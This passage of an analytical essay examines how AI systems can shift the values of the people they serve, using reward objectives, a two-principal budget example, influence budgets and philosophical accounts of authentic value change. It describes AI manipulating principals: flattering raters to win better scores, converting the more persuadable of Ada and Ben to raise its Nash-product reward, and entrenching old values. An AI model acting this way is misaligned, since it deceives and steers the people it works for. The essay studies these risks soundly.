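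The definition also doesn't depend on motive. If engineers rewarded an AI for acting at random, and its actions happened to change people's values, the AI would count as influencing them. This seems sensible, since an accidental shift can matter as much as a deliberate one. But the definition covers good changes as well as bad ones, so a good teacher would count as an influence too.

A bigger difficulty is that the definition requires an action that counts as doing nothing. A recommender has to recommend something, so Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. For Ada and Ben, inaction might mean the AI leaves the budget unspent or keeps paying out under the old terms without discussing them.

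### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI that can change the values it serves. Each objective specifies whose judgement counts when a person's values change.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the rewards, judging each step by the values the person holds at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it |
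| Final reward | The sum of the rewards, judging every step by the values the person holds at the end | People judge best in hindsight |
| Initial reward | The sum of the rewards, judging every step by the values the person holds at the start | An AI that ignores changes of values has no reason to cause them |
| Natural shifts reward | The sum of the rewards, judging each step by the values the person might have held then without the AI, weighted by probability | Values should be free to develop on their own |
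| Constrained real-time reward | The real-time sum, using only policies that leave natural evolution exactly as it was | Pleasing the present self is safe once influence is impossible |
| Myopic reward | The reward for the next step only, by present values | An AI that ignores the future won't try to shape it |
| Privileged reward | The sum of the rewards by one chosen set of values, such as those of a better-informed self | Some values are the right ones for the situation |
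| ParetoUD | No single sum. Every self the person could become must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and worse for none | No self should be worse off than if the AI didn't exist |

The real-time objective has a second flaw, besides the one in Bob's case. Suppose a woman can be in either of two states. In the first, she gives the AI's inaction 5 points and its interference 0. In the second, she scores both 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. Interfering puts her in the second state, so the AI interferes at every step but the last, even though she prefers inaction by 5 points in both states.

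The final objective gives the AI even more freedom, because Bob's first objection no longer counts. Converting Bob raises the AI's score even over a single step, since a converted Bob rates that step at 100 and an ordinary Bob would have rated it at 10. Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers use something close to this objective. According to Carroll and colleagues, this may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since a model can get a good rating by changing the rater's mind.

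Myopic reward is safer for ordinary Bob, because the AI would leave him alone, but if he is already a believer, the AI keeps him a believer. Myopic reward also favours clickbait, and an AI that considers only one step can't do much useful work.

### How scoring by initial values entrenches them

Judging everything by the person's initial values is less cautious than it may look. If the AI learns Bob's values when he is already a believer, it will keep pushing conspiracy theories. If he somehow returns to his ordinary state, it will push him back, because the believer's values still determine its reward. Asking him again every year may not help, since a believer will say he wants more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if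 he would otherwise have come to question them.

An AI that serves a person's initial values can also have a reason to change those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. An AI serving his initial values should persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10, but these ratings don't count because they come from his new values.

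Frozen weights could have a similar effect on Ada and Ben. If the AI judges success by Ada's original interest in forests, and she has to renew the agreement each year, the AI has a reason to keep her from changing her mind.

The natural shifts objective avoids some of this entrenchment because it follows the changes that would have happened anyway. If Charlie would have come to question his habits without the chatbot, the chatbot must take his later values into account. The objective doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the AI, and it gives no weight to improvements in values that only the AI could bring about. The constrained objective prevents all influence, but a tutor or therapist who isn't allowed to affect anyone's outlook isn't much use. In most of the paper's examples, this objective allows only inaction.

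Privileged reward works only if somebody picks values that are right for everything the AI might do. Even then, the life that rates best by those values may be one that changes them, as in Derek's case. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Diana to show that the model alone can't determine which values to pick. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the ratings and how actions change them has to treat the two alike.

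### When every possible self must approve

ParetoUD avoids choosing between selves by requiring every self to rate a policy at least as high as inaction. Inaction always meets this requirement. If inaction is the single best policy by one self's values, no other policy can meet it. This happens with Bob, because his ordinary self gives 10 points to each step without a push, and any policy that includes a push scores lower.

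The rule does permit influence when the selves agree. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's present self and both possible future selves consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the rule allows an AI to argue for either career, but it doesn't determine which.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. This is slightly too broad, because the rule rejects inaction whenever another policy is better for one self and worse for none. However, the objection holds where the selves disagree, and those are the cases where a rule is needed.

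Another problem is that the rule gives a veto to selves who may never exist, because it counts every state that some policy of the AI could produce. If the AI could make Ada hate tree planting, it would need that imaginary Ada's approval before planting any trees, even if it never tried to change her. A more persuasive AI would therefore have less freedom to do ordinary, useful work.

### A motive to convert one of two principals

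Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could describe a group whose combined preferences change, but they don't develop the idea. The discussion below extends the idea to two principals who bargain.

This example uses the version of Ada and Ben's case in which every unit is worth as much as the last and the money goes unspent if they fail to agree. Each year, the AI picks the split with the highest Nash product, and that product is its reward. While Ada cares only about forests, the AI's highest possible reward is 50 × 50 = 2,500. If it persuades her to value a unit for clinics half as much as a unit for forests, clinics get everything, as they did when she changed her mind unprompted, and the reward doubles to 50 × 100 = 5,000.

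Conversion would be worthwhile even if it wasted a whole year's budget. The AI would earn nothing in the first year and 5,000 in each later year, so it would break even after two years. After three, it would have 10,000, compared with 7,500 without conversion.

The AI also gains from smaller changes in Ada's values. If she values clinics k times as much as forests, the highest product it can achieve is 2,500/(1 − k) for k up to one half, and 10,000k for k from one half to 1. The product rises with k and is highest when she values both causes equally. The AI would gain just as much by moving Ben towards forests. This motive would lead it to work on whichever of them was easier to persuade, so the money would go to the more stubborn principal's cause.

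These figures depend on how the AI scales Ada's new utility. They assume that a unit for forests is worth one point both before and after the change. Rescaling changes the size of the Nash product but not the split that maximizes it. If the AI multiplies all of Ada's new scores by s, the best product becomes 5,000s, so the AI's motive to cause the change disappears when s is one half. Below that, the AI has a reason to prevent the change. The table shows three scales that each seem reasonable.

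| How the AI scales Ada's new utility | Best product after conversion |
|---|---|
| Her points for one unit of each cause add up to 1 | 3,333 |
| A unit for forests is still worth 1 point | 5,000 |
| Her best and worst splits of the full budget are 100 points apart | 10,000 |

Each scale describes the same preferences, so Ada's choices could not show which is correct. All three exceed 2,500, which is some evidence for the motive, but someone who thinks her feelings have simply become weaker could defend a lower number.

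A better reward might be the share of the best attainable product that the AI achieves. The best split scores 100% before and after a conversion, on any scale, so the AI gains nothing by changing Ada, but it has no reason to avoid changing her either. An AI that sometimes makes mistakes would still do better with principals whose best compromise is easy to find.

Changing the disagreement point can also help. If each principal would spend half the budget alone when negotiations fail, the highest possible product of their gains is zero both before and after the conversion. The motive for conversion could return if the principals had something to trade.

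In the extension, what ParetoUD permits also depends on what happens if the AI does nothing. If the money sits idle, the original Ada has no objection to spending it all on clinics, since forests get nothing either way. Ben and the converted Ada both prefer this to inaction, so ParetoUD would let the AI convert her. If inaction instead leaves the old terms in place, the original Ada objects to giving forests less than 50 and Ben objects to giving clinics less than 50, so the AI can only keep the existing split.

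### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would limit how far an AI may act on the motive instead of trying to remove it. At each step, they measure the distance between the values they expect the person to have under the AI's policy and under a chosen baseline policy. Each distance has a cap, and the sum over the whole period must stay within a budget. The baseline needn't be inaction. For an AI tutor, it could be a human tutor, so that the AI may influence a student about as much as a good teacher would.

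A cap would limit the damage in Ada's case. If the AI could raise k to at most 0.1, forests would get about 44 units instead of 50. But the AI would still gain by raising k to 0.1, because the product would rise from 2,500 to about 2,778.

The formula compares expected values, or averages, so an AI that was equally likely to push someone left or right could have a large effect without using any of its budget. The definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues use would detect this effect because it compares whole distributions. As written, the cap for each step limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any time. She could therefore move the whole distance in one step, even though Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on speed.

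Early influence uses more of the budget than late influence. If the AI raises k by 0.1 in the first of ten years and the change lasts, it uses ten times as much of the budget as it would by doing the same in the tenth year. This makes sense for effects within the period, but it encourages an AI to save its influence for the end, because the sum leaves out consequences after the period.

Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose and defend. They also acknowledge that a baseline without intervention suits some people badly, such as an addict whose values would get worse without help. One of their other constraints requires the person to endorse the whole course of events at the end. On its own, this has the same weakness as the final objective, since a converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Another requires that the AI not increase factual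 errors in the beliefs that a person's preferences depend on. That would help if the AI had misled Ada about clinics, but not if it had changed her mind with one-sided appeals to true facts.

They say little about the case of several users, except that it is harder because people influence one another. Even equal budgets might not be fair to Ada and Ben. The AI could use all of Ada's budget and none of Ben's, which would stay within both budgets but still favour Ben.

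### Assistants that learn only from past preferences

An AI can also entrench values without any motive to do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model users whose personal assistants learn what they want from their past behaviour. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it gradually, and its conversation pulls her back towards that picture. Meanwhile, she tries to adapt to changing social conditions. For one user and one assistant,

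change in user's values = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in assistant's picture = λ(V − M).

V stands for her values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would suit present conditions. The parameter α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant learns, and w is how fast she adapts.

If E moves at a constant rate, V eventually lags it by a constant (α + λ)/(λw) steps. With a typical setting of w = 0.05, a user with no pull from an assistant is 20 steps behind. With α and λ both at 0.1, she is 40 steps behind, and if α rises to 0.5, she is 120 steps behind. Faster learning reduces the lag, which is 24 steps when α is 0.1 and λ is 0.5.

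The distance between the user and the assistant's picture of her is always 1/λ steps, however strong the pull. An assistant that strongly holds her back therefore seems to understand her just as well as one that barely affects her. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because in their model people keep using an assistant as long as it matches their values. When they simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions, a population with a weak pull (0.1) soon recovered, while one with a strong pull (0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants.

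They also prove that the total error, which covers both what the user does herself and what she delegates to the assistant, rises with α. So within the model, even a slight pull towards the past increases the error. They connect the result with Pettigrew's proposal to give weight to past, present and future selves, since an assistant that learns only from the past gives future selves no weight.

They propose weakening the pull when a user's values are far from E. If that were the only change, the assistant would keep its outdated picture of her values and pull her back towards them once the pull strengthened again, so they also make the assistant learn faster. But a real assistant would have to estimate E, which means knowing which values suit the times. The model also assumes that moving towards E is good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if a society were abandoning its protections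 for human rights, a pull towards people's earlier values might be a safeguard. The model also assumes that the pull exists, and only experiments can show how strong it is in practice.

Slow learning can be useful in a shared AI. With a learning rate of 0.1, the assistant keeps 90% of its old picture of a person at each update. This is the same rule as the historical discounting that let an agent finish most of its plan while its preferences changed. In that case the old weights affected only what the agent did, but the assistant's old picture also affects what the person comes to want. Ada and Ben could let the AI's spending follow their new values slowly, to protect unfinished projects, and still forbid it to use its old picture of Ada when it discusses forests and clinics with her.

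## Philosophical accounts of which value changes are a person's own

Ratings alone couldn't separate Diana's nudges from Bob's conspiracy theories. Philosophers who study autonomy and responsibility look at other facts, such as what a person thinks of her new desire and how she came to have it. Ada and Ben would need facts like these to use screened tracking.

A change can be Ada's own even if it is an induced shift. If the AI tells her something true and important about clinics that nobody else would have told her, most people would still call her new view her own. Comparing that view with the one she would have held without the AI therefore can't determine whether the change is hers.

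Here are four ways Ada's change of mind in the third year could have come about. In each, she ends up caring equally about forests and clinics and says she is glad of the change.

- The AI gives her true arguments for clinics, along with the best objections to them.
- The AI praises her compassion whenever she mentions clinics and turns cool when she mentions forests. After some months she gives in.
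- The AI tells her nothing false, but it picks out clinics that succeeded and forests that failed.
- No single conversation changes her mind. After years of using the AI, she finds that she sees things this way, and she fully endorses it.

### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that persons are distinguished by their ability to care about which of their desires move them. As course notes from Pomona College set out his terms, a second-order desire is a desire to have some other desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that some other desire move one to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, since he doesn't want to take the drug. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that a different desire would win, so the force that moves him is in a sense not his own.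 A willing addict would take the drug whatever he thought about his craving, but he is happy with it, so Frankfurt says he acts of his own free will.

All four Adas pass this test. Frankfurt accepted such results. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as saying that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way", as long as his desires and attitudes fit together reasonably well.

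This is hard to accept in the case of flattery, because a manipulator can change both what Ada wants and what she wants to want. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) gives the example of Beth, who wants to study after someone manipulates her, and also wants to want to. Requiring a person's desires to fit together doesn't help much, because conditioning can produce coherent desires and even a coherent life, as Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) points out. Thorough manipulation is worse than clumsy manipulation, yet the changes it makes are more likely to count as Ada's own because they leave her less conflicted.

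Endorsement can also favour the wrong desire. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't feel that way. Her reluctance seems more truly hers than her wish to be rid of it. For a similar reason, Ada might feel guilty about still loving forests.

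Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends Frankfurt's conclusion with a version of Beth whom manipulators turn into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then injures someone out of malice, Talbert thinks it reasonable to blame her, because blame is a response to ill will and her ill will is real wherever it came from. Talbert may be right about blame, but Ben wants to know whether Ada's new view should move 25 units of a shared budget. Ada could be answerable for what she does with a value without being entitled to have others rearrange their plans around it.

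### How the value arose

On historical accounts, whether a value is a person's own also depends on how it developed. In *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), Mele quotes the three conditions that John Christman first proposed for a desire to be autonomous: (1) the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended to it; (2) the lack of resistance isn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection; and (3) her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

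In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman gives a later version of the test, based on how a person would feel about a trait now if she knew how she had acquired it. He imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, and who has suppressed the memory. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. Someone else may think her parents were too strict and still accept the character they gave her. A person's dislike of how she acquired a trait therefore doesn't put her autonomy in question unless it would make her want to be rid of the trait.

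Christman requires only that a person would not feel alienated from a trait, where alienation means wanting to reject it and resist its effects. She needn't be enthusiastic about the trait or have actually reflected on it, as long as she would accept it if she did reflect. She must also be able to change the traits she does feel alienated from, which excludes the unwilling addict.

Suppose the flattered Ada reads three years of logs and sees that the praise always came when she mentioned clinics. She might feel disgusted and lose interest in clinics. Or she might decide that she was silly to need the praise but that clinics matter anyway. Christman's test would reject her original change of mind in the first case and accept it in the second, which seems right.

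Ada already has the new values when she reads the logs, so they may affect how she judges the change. Christman raises this objection to a similar view of Robert Young's in a note to his 1991 paper, arguing that fierce conditioning could make a person identify with a desire even after she learns its source. He therefore discounts reflection under distorting influences, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that leaves little room for questions. Someone must then judge whether three years with a flattering AI are more like such an education or like having an admiring friend.

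Mele's best-known cases are more extreme. An exceptionally kind woman, who worked hard to become kind, wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer, which manipulators gave her overnight. Mele argues that a person is not responsible for an action if four conditions hold together:

- For years his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- He was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, without his consent or responsibility, suddenly and radically transformed them.
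- The new values leave him unable to bring himself to do otherwise, or able to only because of other values that the manipulators implanted.

None of the four Adas meets these conditions. Her values changed over months or years, and caring about clinics as well as forests is not a radical reversal. She may still not be responsible for her new values, because Mele describes one way to lose responsibility and there may be others. He imagines a badly behaved little boy, Mike, whom manipulators make kind overnight. Mike is too young to have long-standing values that he is responsible for, so the conditions don't apply to him. Mele is still strongly disinclined to hold him responsible for his kindness the next morning, because Mike didn't consent and would have had no chance of acting kindly without the manipulation. These two considerations are easier to apply to gradual influence than the conditions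 are.

Mele also prefers to require the absence of a bad history rather than the presence of a good one. His reason is an exotic case, a being who comes into existence fully formed and might be responsible for its first action despite having no history. But the preference would still matter in a screen, because Ada wouldn't have to prove where her values came from. Anyone who wanted to discount them would have to show that something had gone wrong.

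Whether a value is a person's own may also depend on how she keeps it. *Beyond History* takes up another of Mele's points, that full autonomy requires a person to be autonomous in keeping a value as well as in acquiring it. If the AI still praises clinics every day, Ada may be unable to reconsider them freely even if she first came to care about them on her own.

### Sound processes and sound results

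On procedural accounts, a value change is a person's own if it came about in a good way, usually through informed deliberation without pressure. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for some purpose, with the open inquiry that Socrates practised. It describes such inquiry as the only general model so far for changing someone's view while preserving their autonomy. In Ada's case, a change caused by true arguments passes the procedural test, and one caused by flattery fails. Slanted facts are harder to judge, because she may reason flawlessly from the information she has. A procedural test therefore has to cover what information reached her as well as how she reasoned about it.

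Experts often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, finds counterexamples to the usual criteria. One criterion is that manipulation must be hidden, but buyers may know exactly why an estate agent bakes cookies to make a house smell homely and be drawn in anyway. Another is that manipulation must bypass reasoning, but this wrongly includes ordinary testimony, which people often accept without deliberating, and leaves out some charm and peer pressure. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) reports a distinction that would help with these omissions. Manipulation, such as flattery, can either bypass reason or counter it by stirring up emotions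 that the person is aware of.

Another common criterion is an intention to trick someone. This works for fraudsters who use AI as a tool, but an AI may have no intentions at all. A company can let software test several web pages and automatically adopt the one that sells most, without anyone intending the tricks that increased its sales. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the general question of how to evaluate influence when no identifiable human intention explains it.

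Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why the influencer chose that method. By this criterion, the AI manipulated even the Ada who heard true arguments if it used them only because they raised her satisfaction score and would have used flattery had that worked better. It seems unfair to discount her new view for that, since the reasons she heard were good. But Ben learns that the AI may well try flattery next time, so the criterion seems more useful for inspecting the AI than for judging what Ada now believes.

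Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges influence by its result instead of its process. He defines a statement as manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. In these conditions, she has been given all the available relevant information and has had adequate time to think, but she needn't be especially rational. A television channel that reports a long series of crimes by members of one group can therefore manipulate its viewers without making a false statement. The slanted facts about forests and clinics are the same kind of case.

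This test has the advantage that nobody has to decide which cause is better. In principle, researchers could run it by comparing what people choose before hearing from an AI, what they choose afterwards, and what they endorse after examining the evidence properly. Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of hours of work for even one model, so he proposes separate AI systems that flag misleading statements and supply missing context.

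The test works less well when values have changed. If Ada gets a month off and every public fact about forests and clinics, she will judge them by the standards she has now. If she had done the same before she met the AI, she might have reached a different conclusion, and the definition doesn't specify which conclusion to use. Flattery also passes the test if it leads her to the view she would have reached anyway. Tarsney seems content with that, since he cares where the influence leads, but Ada could reasonably object to the flattery.

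### Sour grapes, parenthood and a music class

A person's values can also change to fit her circumstances without anyone trying to persuade her. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If policy should simply satisfy preferences, there is no objection to keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster argues that in the extreme case, people's preferences would adapt so completely that any policy would satisfy them, and the aim of satisfying preferences would give no guidance.

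Suppose the AI keeps telling Ada that no forest project is worth funding this year, and eventually she stops asking. If it then moves her money to clinics because she no longer minds, it is justifying further neglect by a change that its own neglect caused. A shared AI helps decide which options its principals see, so it could raise their satisfaction by offering them fewer options.

People sometimes adjust their desires sensibly, like a runner with bad knees who takes up swimming. Elster calls this character planning and has no objection to it, but Colburn finds that he never satisfactorily distinguishes it from adaptive preference formation. Both have causes, so having a cause can't be the difference. Conscious planning isn't required for a desire to be acceptable, since people get hungry and sleepy without planning to. Shaping by a higher-order preference doesn't separate the two either,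 because the obedient wife's preferences were shaped that way. Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he saw why he believed it, whereas the runner knows about his knees and likes swimming anyway.

Other changes are hard to judge in advance. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that someone who has never had a child can't know what parenthood will be like for her, and that it may change what she cares about. So she can't choose simply by estimating how much she would value each life. This is a problem for any screen that asks whether the earlier Ada would have approved, because she may not have been able to understand why the later Ada values clinics. Asking the later Ada instead doesn't solve the problem,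 since successful manipulation would also produce her approval.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers a partial answer. A student may take a music class because she wants to appreciate music that she doesn't yet enjoy much. She has some sense of its value, knows that this sense is incomplete, and works to improve it. If Ada spent years visiting clinics and questioning the AI because she wanted to understand what Ben saw in them, the new value is partly her own achievement. If she drifted into it, this explanation doesn't apply. Effort is evidence that Ada took part in the change, but it is little evidence of whether anyone misled her, since recruits to a cult can also work very hard at believing.

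### Verdicts on the four Adas

Klenk and Tarsney define manipulation, not ownership, so the table counts a change as Ada's own if they would find no manipulation behind it.

| Account | True arguments | Flattery | Slanted facts | Years of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Christman | Own | Not own if the logs make her disown it | Not own if learning of the slant makes her disown it | Own if she can still reflect freely |
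| Mele's four conditions | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Socratic inquiry | Own | Not own | Not own | Own only if she has since examined it |
| Tarsney | Own if the full evidence supports it for her | Not own, unless full evidence would lead her there too | Not own, with the same exception | Unclear which Ada should reflect |
| Klenk | Depends on why the AI used them | Not own if the AI used it because it worked | Not own if the AI chose them because they worked | Depends on what guided the AI |
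| Elster, as Colburn revises him | Own | Not own if it works only while she is unaware of it | Not own if she can't see the slant | Not own if she unknowingly adapted to what the AI offered |
| Paul | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Callard | Own if she was trying to understand clinics | Not own if she was only after praise | Partly own if she was trying to understand | Own if she worked towards it |

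The accounts disagree most about the last Ada. There may be no moment when anything went wrong, or even when anything happened. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak or uncertain. Each time Ada approves a grant to a clinic, she may come to like clinics slightly more, and nothing in the logs would look like manipulation.

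### If every value has an outside cause

One could object that all values can be traced to influences a person didn't choose. Ada may love forests because her father did, and she never chose her father. Frankfurt's account faces this objection when critics ask what gives a second-order desire its authority, since appealing to a third-order desire only repeats the question. Historical accounts face it when they trace values back to early childhood. Christman agrees that nobody is self-made and sees the task as sorting outside influences into better and worse ones.

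Ada and Ben have an easier task, because they can take the values each of them had at signing as given and examine only what has changed since. This privileges the old values, perhaps undeservedly, since Ada's father might have been a flatterer too. But Ben accepted those values when he made the agreement, and the screen doesn't have to certify that anyone's values are pure, because its purpose is to protect the agreement from interference by the AI that carries it out.

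A more practical objection is that people know very little about why they value what they do. Christman himself collects evidence that people tend to credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances, and that they regularly misidentify their own motives. Reflection can even make their self-knowledge worse. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, for example, Jude loves his cousin Sue but persuades himself that he feels only platonic concern for her as a relative.

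Christman replies by distinguishing two reasons for letting people speak for their own values. The first is that people know their own values best, which is often false. The second is that it is up to them which values to adopt, even if their self-knowledge is inaccurate. The second reason is a good one for taking Ada's word for what she values now, but not for whether the AI flattered her into it, which is a factual question about the past. The AI's logs might give her a better history of this change than most people have of their upbringing, provided the AI doesn't summarise them.

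Strict tests would also disqualify much ordinary moral learning. Parents praise a child for sharing her toys long before she can follow an argument about fairness. Kanwal and Tran trace to Aristotle the idea that moral education should shape desire through habit, and note that many institutions shape people's values deliberately. Examining a commitment could also damage it. Christman describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering whether her relationship is worth it. Even if she has concluded that it is, her partner will probably be hurt. A yearly review of whether Ada really cares about forests could weaken her commitment in a similar way.

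Christman's test avoids much of this problem, because most people don't want to lose their habits of fairness when they remember how they learned them. One could also hold AI to a higher standard than parents and friends, as Tarsney recommends. People are about equally persuasive, which limits how much harm mild deception does, and no one person can tailor messages to millions of people. Rules that couldn't be enforced on human conversation might also be enforceable on AI.

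Counting a change of heart caused by a friend's praise, but not the same change caused by an AI's, makes more sense as a matter of incentives. An AI that gains from making its principals easier to satisfy loses that reason to flatter Ada if the changes its flattery produces never affect how the money is allocated.

### What a screen could ask

Researchers already use rough tests of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives instructions for classifying conversations in which an AI changes a user's moral judgements in ways that don't reflect her "authentic values", such as when she adopts its confident verdicts uncritically. A screen for Ada could use more specific questions, though each would miss something.

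| Question | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Do you want to have this value, without reservations? | Manipulation thorough enough to produce endorsement |
| Now that you have seen how you came to hold it, do you want to be rid of it? | Influence that also changed how she judges her own past |
| Could you question the AI and disagree without pressure? | Slanted evidence, and values she soundly learned through habit or example |
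| Do you still hold it after time with the facts and arguments the AI left out? | Flattery that led to a view she would have reached anyway, and changes in the standards she reflects with |
| Would you still hold it if the AI had offered you more options? | Influence that had nothing to do with which options were available |
| Were you trying to understand or acquire this value? | Dishonest guidance that she eagerly followed |
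| For the AI's designers: what made it influence her in this way? | Harm from an AI that aims to reveal reasons but is biased or mistaken |

The question about omitted facts is probably the most useful, because asking it properly can also repair some of the damage. Kanwal and Tran cite earlier research in which students' preferences about their education changed when someone corrected their mistaken theories about it. If Ada still wants to support clinics after seeing the failed clinics and the thriving forests, her answer deserves more weight than before.

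Combining questions helps only if they fail in different cases. Suppose 90% of genuine changes and 40% of manipulated ones pass each of three questions. If the errors were independent, about 73% of genuine changes and 6% of manipulated ones would pass all three. But a manipulation that makes Ada endorse a value may well make her content with its history too. If the same manipulated changes pass each question, 40% of manipulated changes still pass all three.

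The examiner should also have no stake in the result. Ben is a poor choice because clinics gain 25 units if Ada passes, and so is the shared AI, because it would be judging its own conversations.

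## Law and medicine: Ulysses contracts and advance directives

Ada could have told the AI at the start to ignore her if she ever lost interest in forests. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a similar precaution. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, so if he loses them, she should regard the man asking for her consent as only his later self.

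Years later, the husband's ideals have faded. He is of sound mind, and he asks his wife to do what she promised him she wouldn't, telling her that he releases her from the promise. A bound AI would be in the wife's position, because the person instructing it would be the one who once told it not to follow such instructions.

### Who can release the wife from her promise

Most people think that someone who receives a promise can waive it unless something clouds his judgement. Parfit accepts exceptions for addiction, extreme pain and extraordinary temptation. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can refuse him even when he begs, because the craving distorts his judgement. The Russian has no such craving, so if his wife is still bound by her promise, it must be because he is in some sense no longer the man she made it to.

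Parfit's account of personal identity supplies such a sense. Two parts of a life are connected, strongly or weakly, if there are direct psychological links between them, such as a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a lasting character trait. On what Parfit calls the Complex View, a person's survival consists in these links and chains of them, much as a nation's survival consists in continuities of people and government. Historians can speak of Medieval England and Post-Imperial England without looking for a further fact that makes them one country. The wife can likewise distinguish the young socialist from the cynical man he became. She made her promise to the young man, and nobody is left who can release her from it, just as nobody can release someone from a promise to help the children of a friend who has since died. Parfit grants that this conclusion doesn't strictly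 follow from the Complex View, and claims only that the view makes it more plausible.

The same view also limits what a promiser can commit to. Parfit thinks that a woman can promise to help a friend and all the friend's later selves, but that she may be unable to promise on behalf of her own later selves, since people can bind only themselves. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) uses this point to object to the example, arguing that if the middle-aged man really is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. This seems a good objection, because the young man never owned the estates. He treats his later self as a stranger who can't waive the promise, yet gives away that self's land as if it were his own.

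The wife will have changed too. Beck supposes that twenty years have passed, long enough for her links to the woman who made the promise to weaken considerably. If they have weakened as much as her husband's, she is no longer bound. And if his change counts as a death, she is now his widow, but the document requires the consent of his wife. Something similar could happen with an AI, because developers replace their models often. The model that takes Ada's instruction will probably not be the one she later asks to disregard it. She couldn't count on the model's loyalty, so she would have to rely on the written terms and whoever enforces them.

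Beck also points out that a man who loses his socialist ideals keeps many of his memories, traits and projects. The husband would then keep part of his power to release his wife from her obligation, but she would still be partly bound by it, and it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. Ada has changed much less. She still cares about forests and now also cares about clinics, so by any sensible measure she is almost entirely the person who signed.

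Some Kantians accept Parfit's account of identity but deny that it should guide decisions. Christine Korsgaard argues that a person has one body and must act as one agent, and that much of what people do today makes sense only as part of a plan they will finish later. If that is right, the older man who asks is the same man who received the promise, so he can waive it. Anomaly, in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, thinks the Kantian replies fail. One could also give the young man's views some weight, as Pettigrew proposes for past selves generally, without denying that he and the older man are the same person.

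*How should we treat our future selves?* argues that a future self has a right to an "open present", meaning a claim to pursue her own principles of action. The Russian may have violated his future self's right, although a man who has lost his estates but kept his freedom can still live by most principles.

Building the idea of successive selves into an AI would be dangerous. No court has a test for whether someone has become a later self, so an AI that could refuse instructions on this ground would have an excuse to ignore almost anyone who had changed. The wife can at least point to a single ideal that her husband named in advance.

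### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

The wife might also have refused because she took her husband's change of mind as proof that he could no longer make considered judgements. Parfit sets this possibility aside, but psychiatrists and lawmakers have designed self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, for similar cases. In these documents, people agree in advance to psychiatric care that they expect to refuse when they are ill. The name comes from Homer's story, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listens to the Sirens. The directives suit conditions such as bipolar disorder, where people usually recover between episodes and can learn from one episode what they will need in the next.

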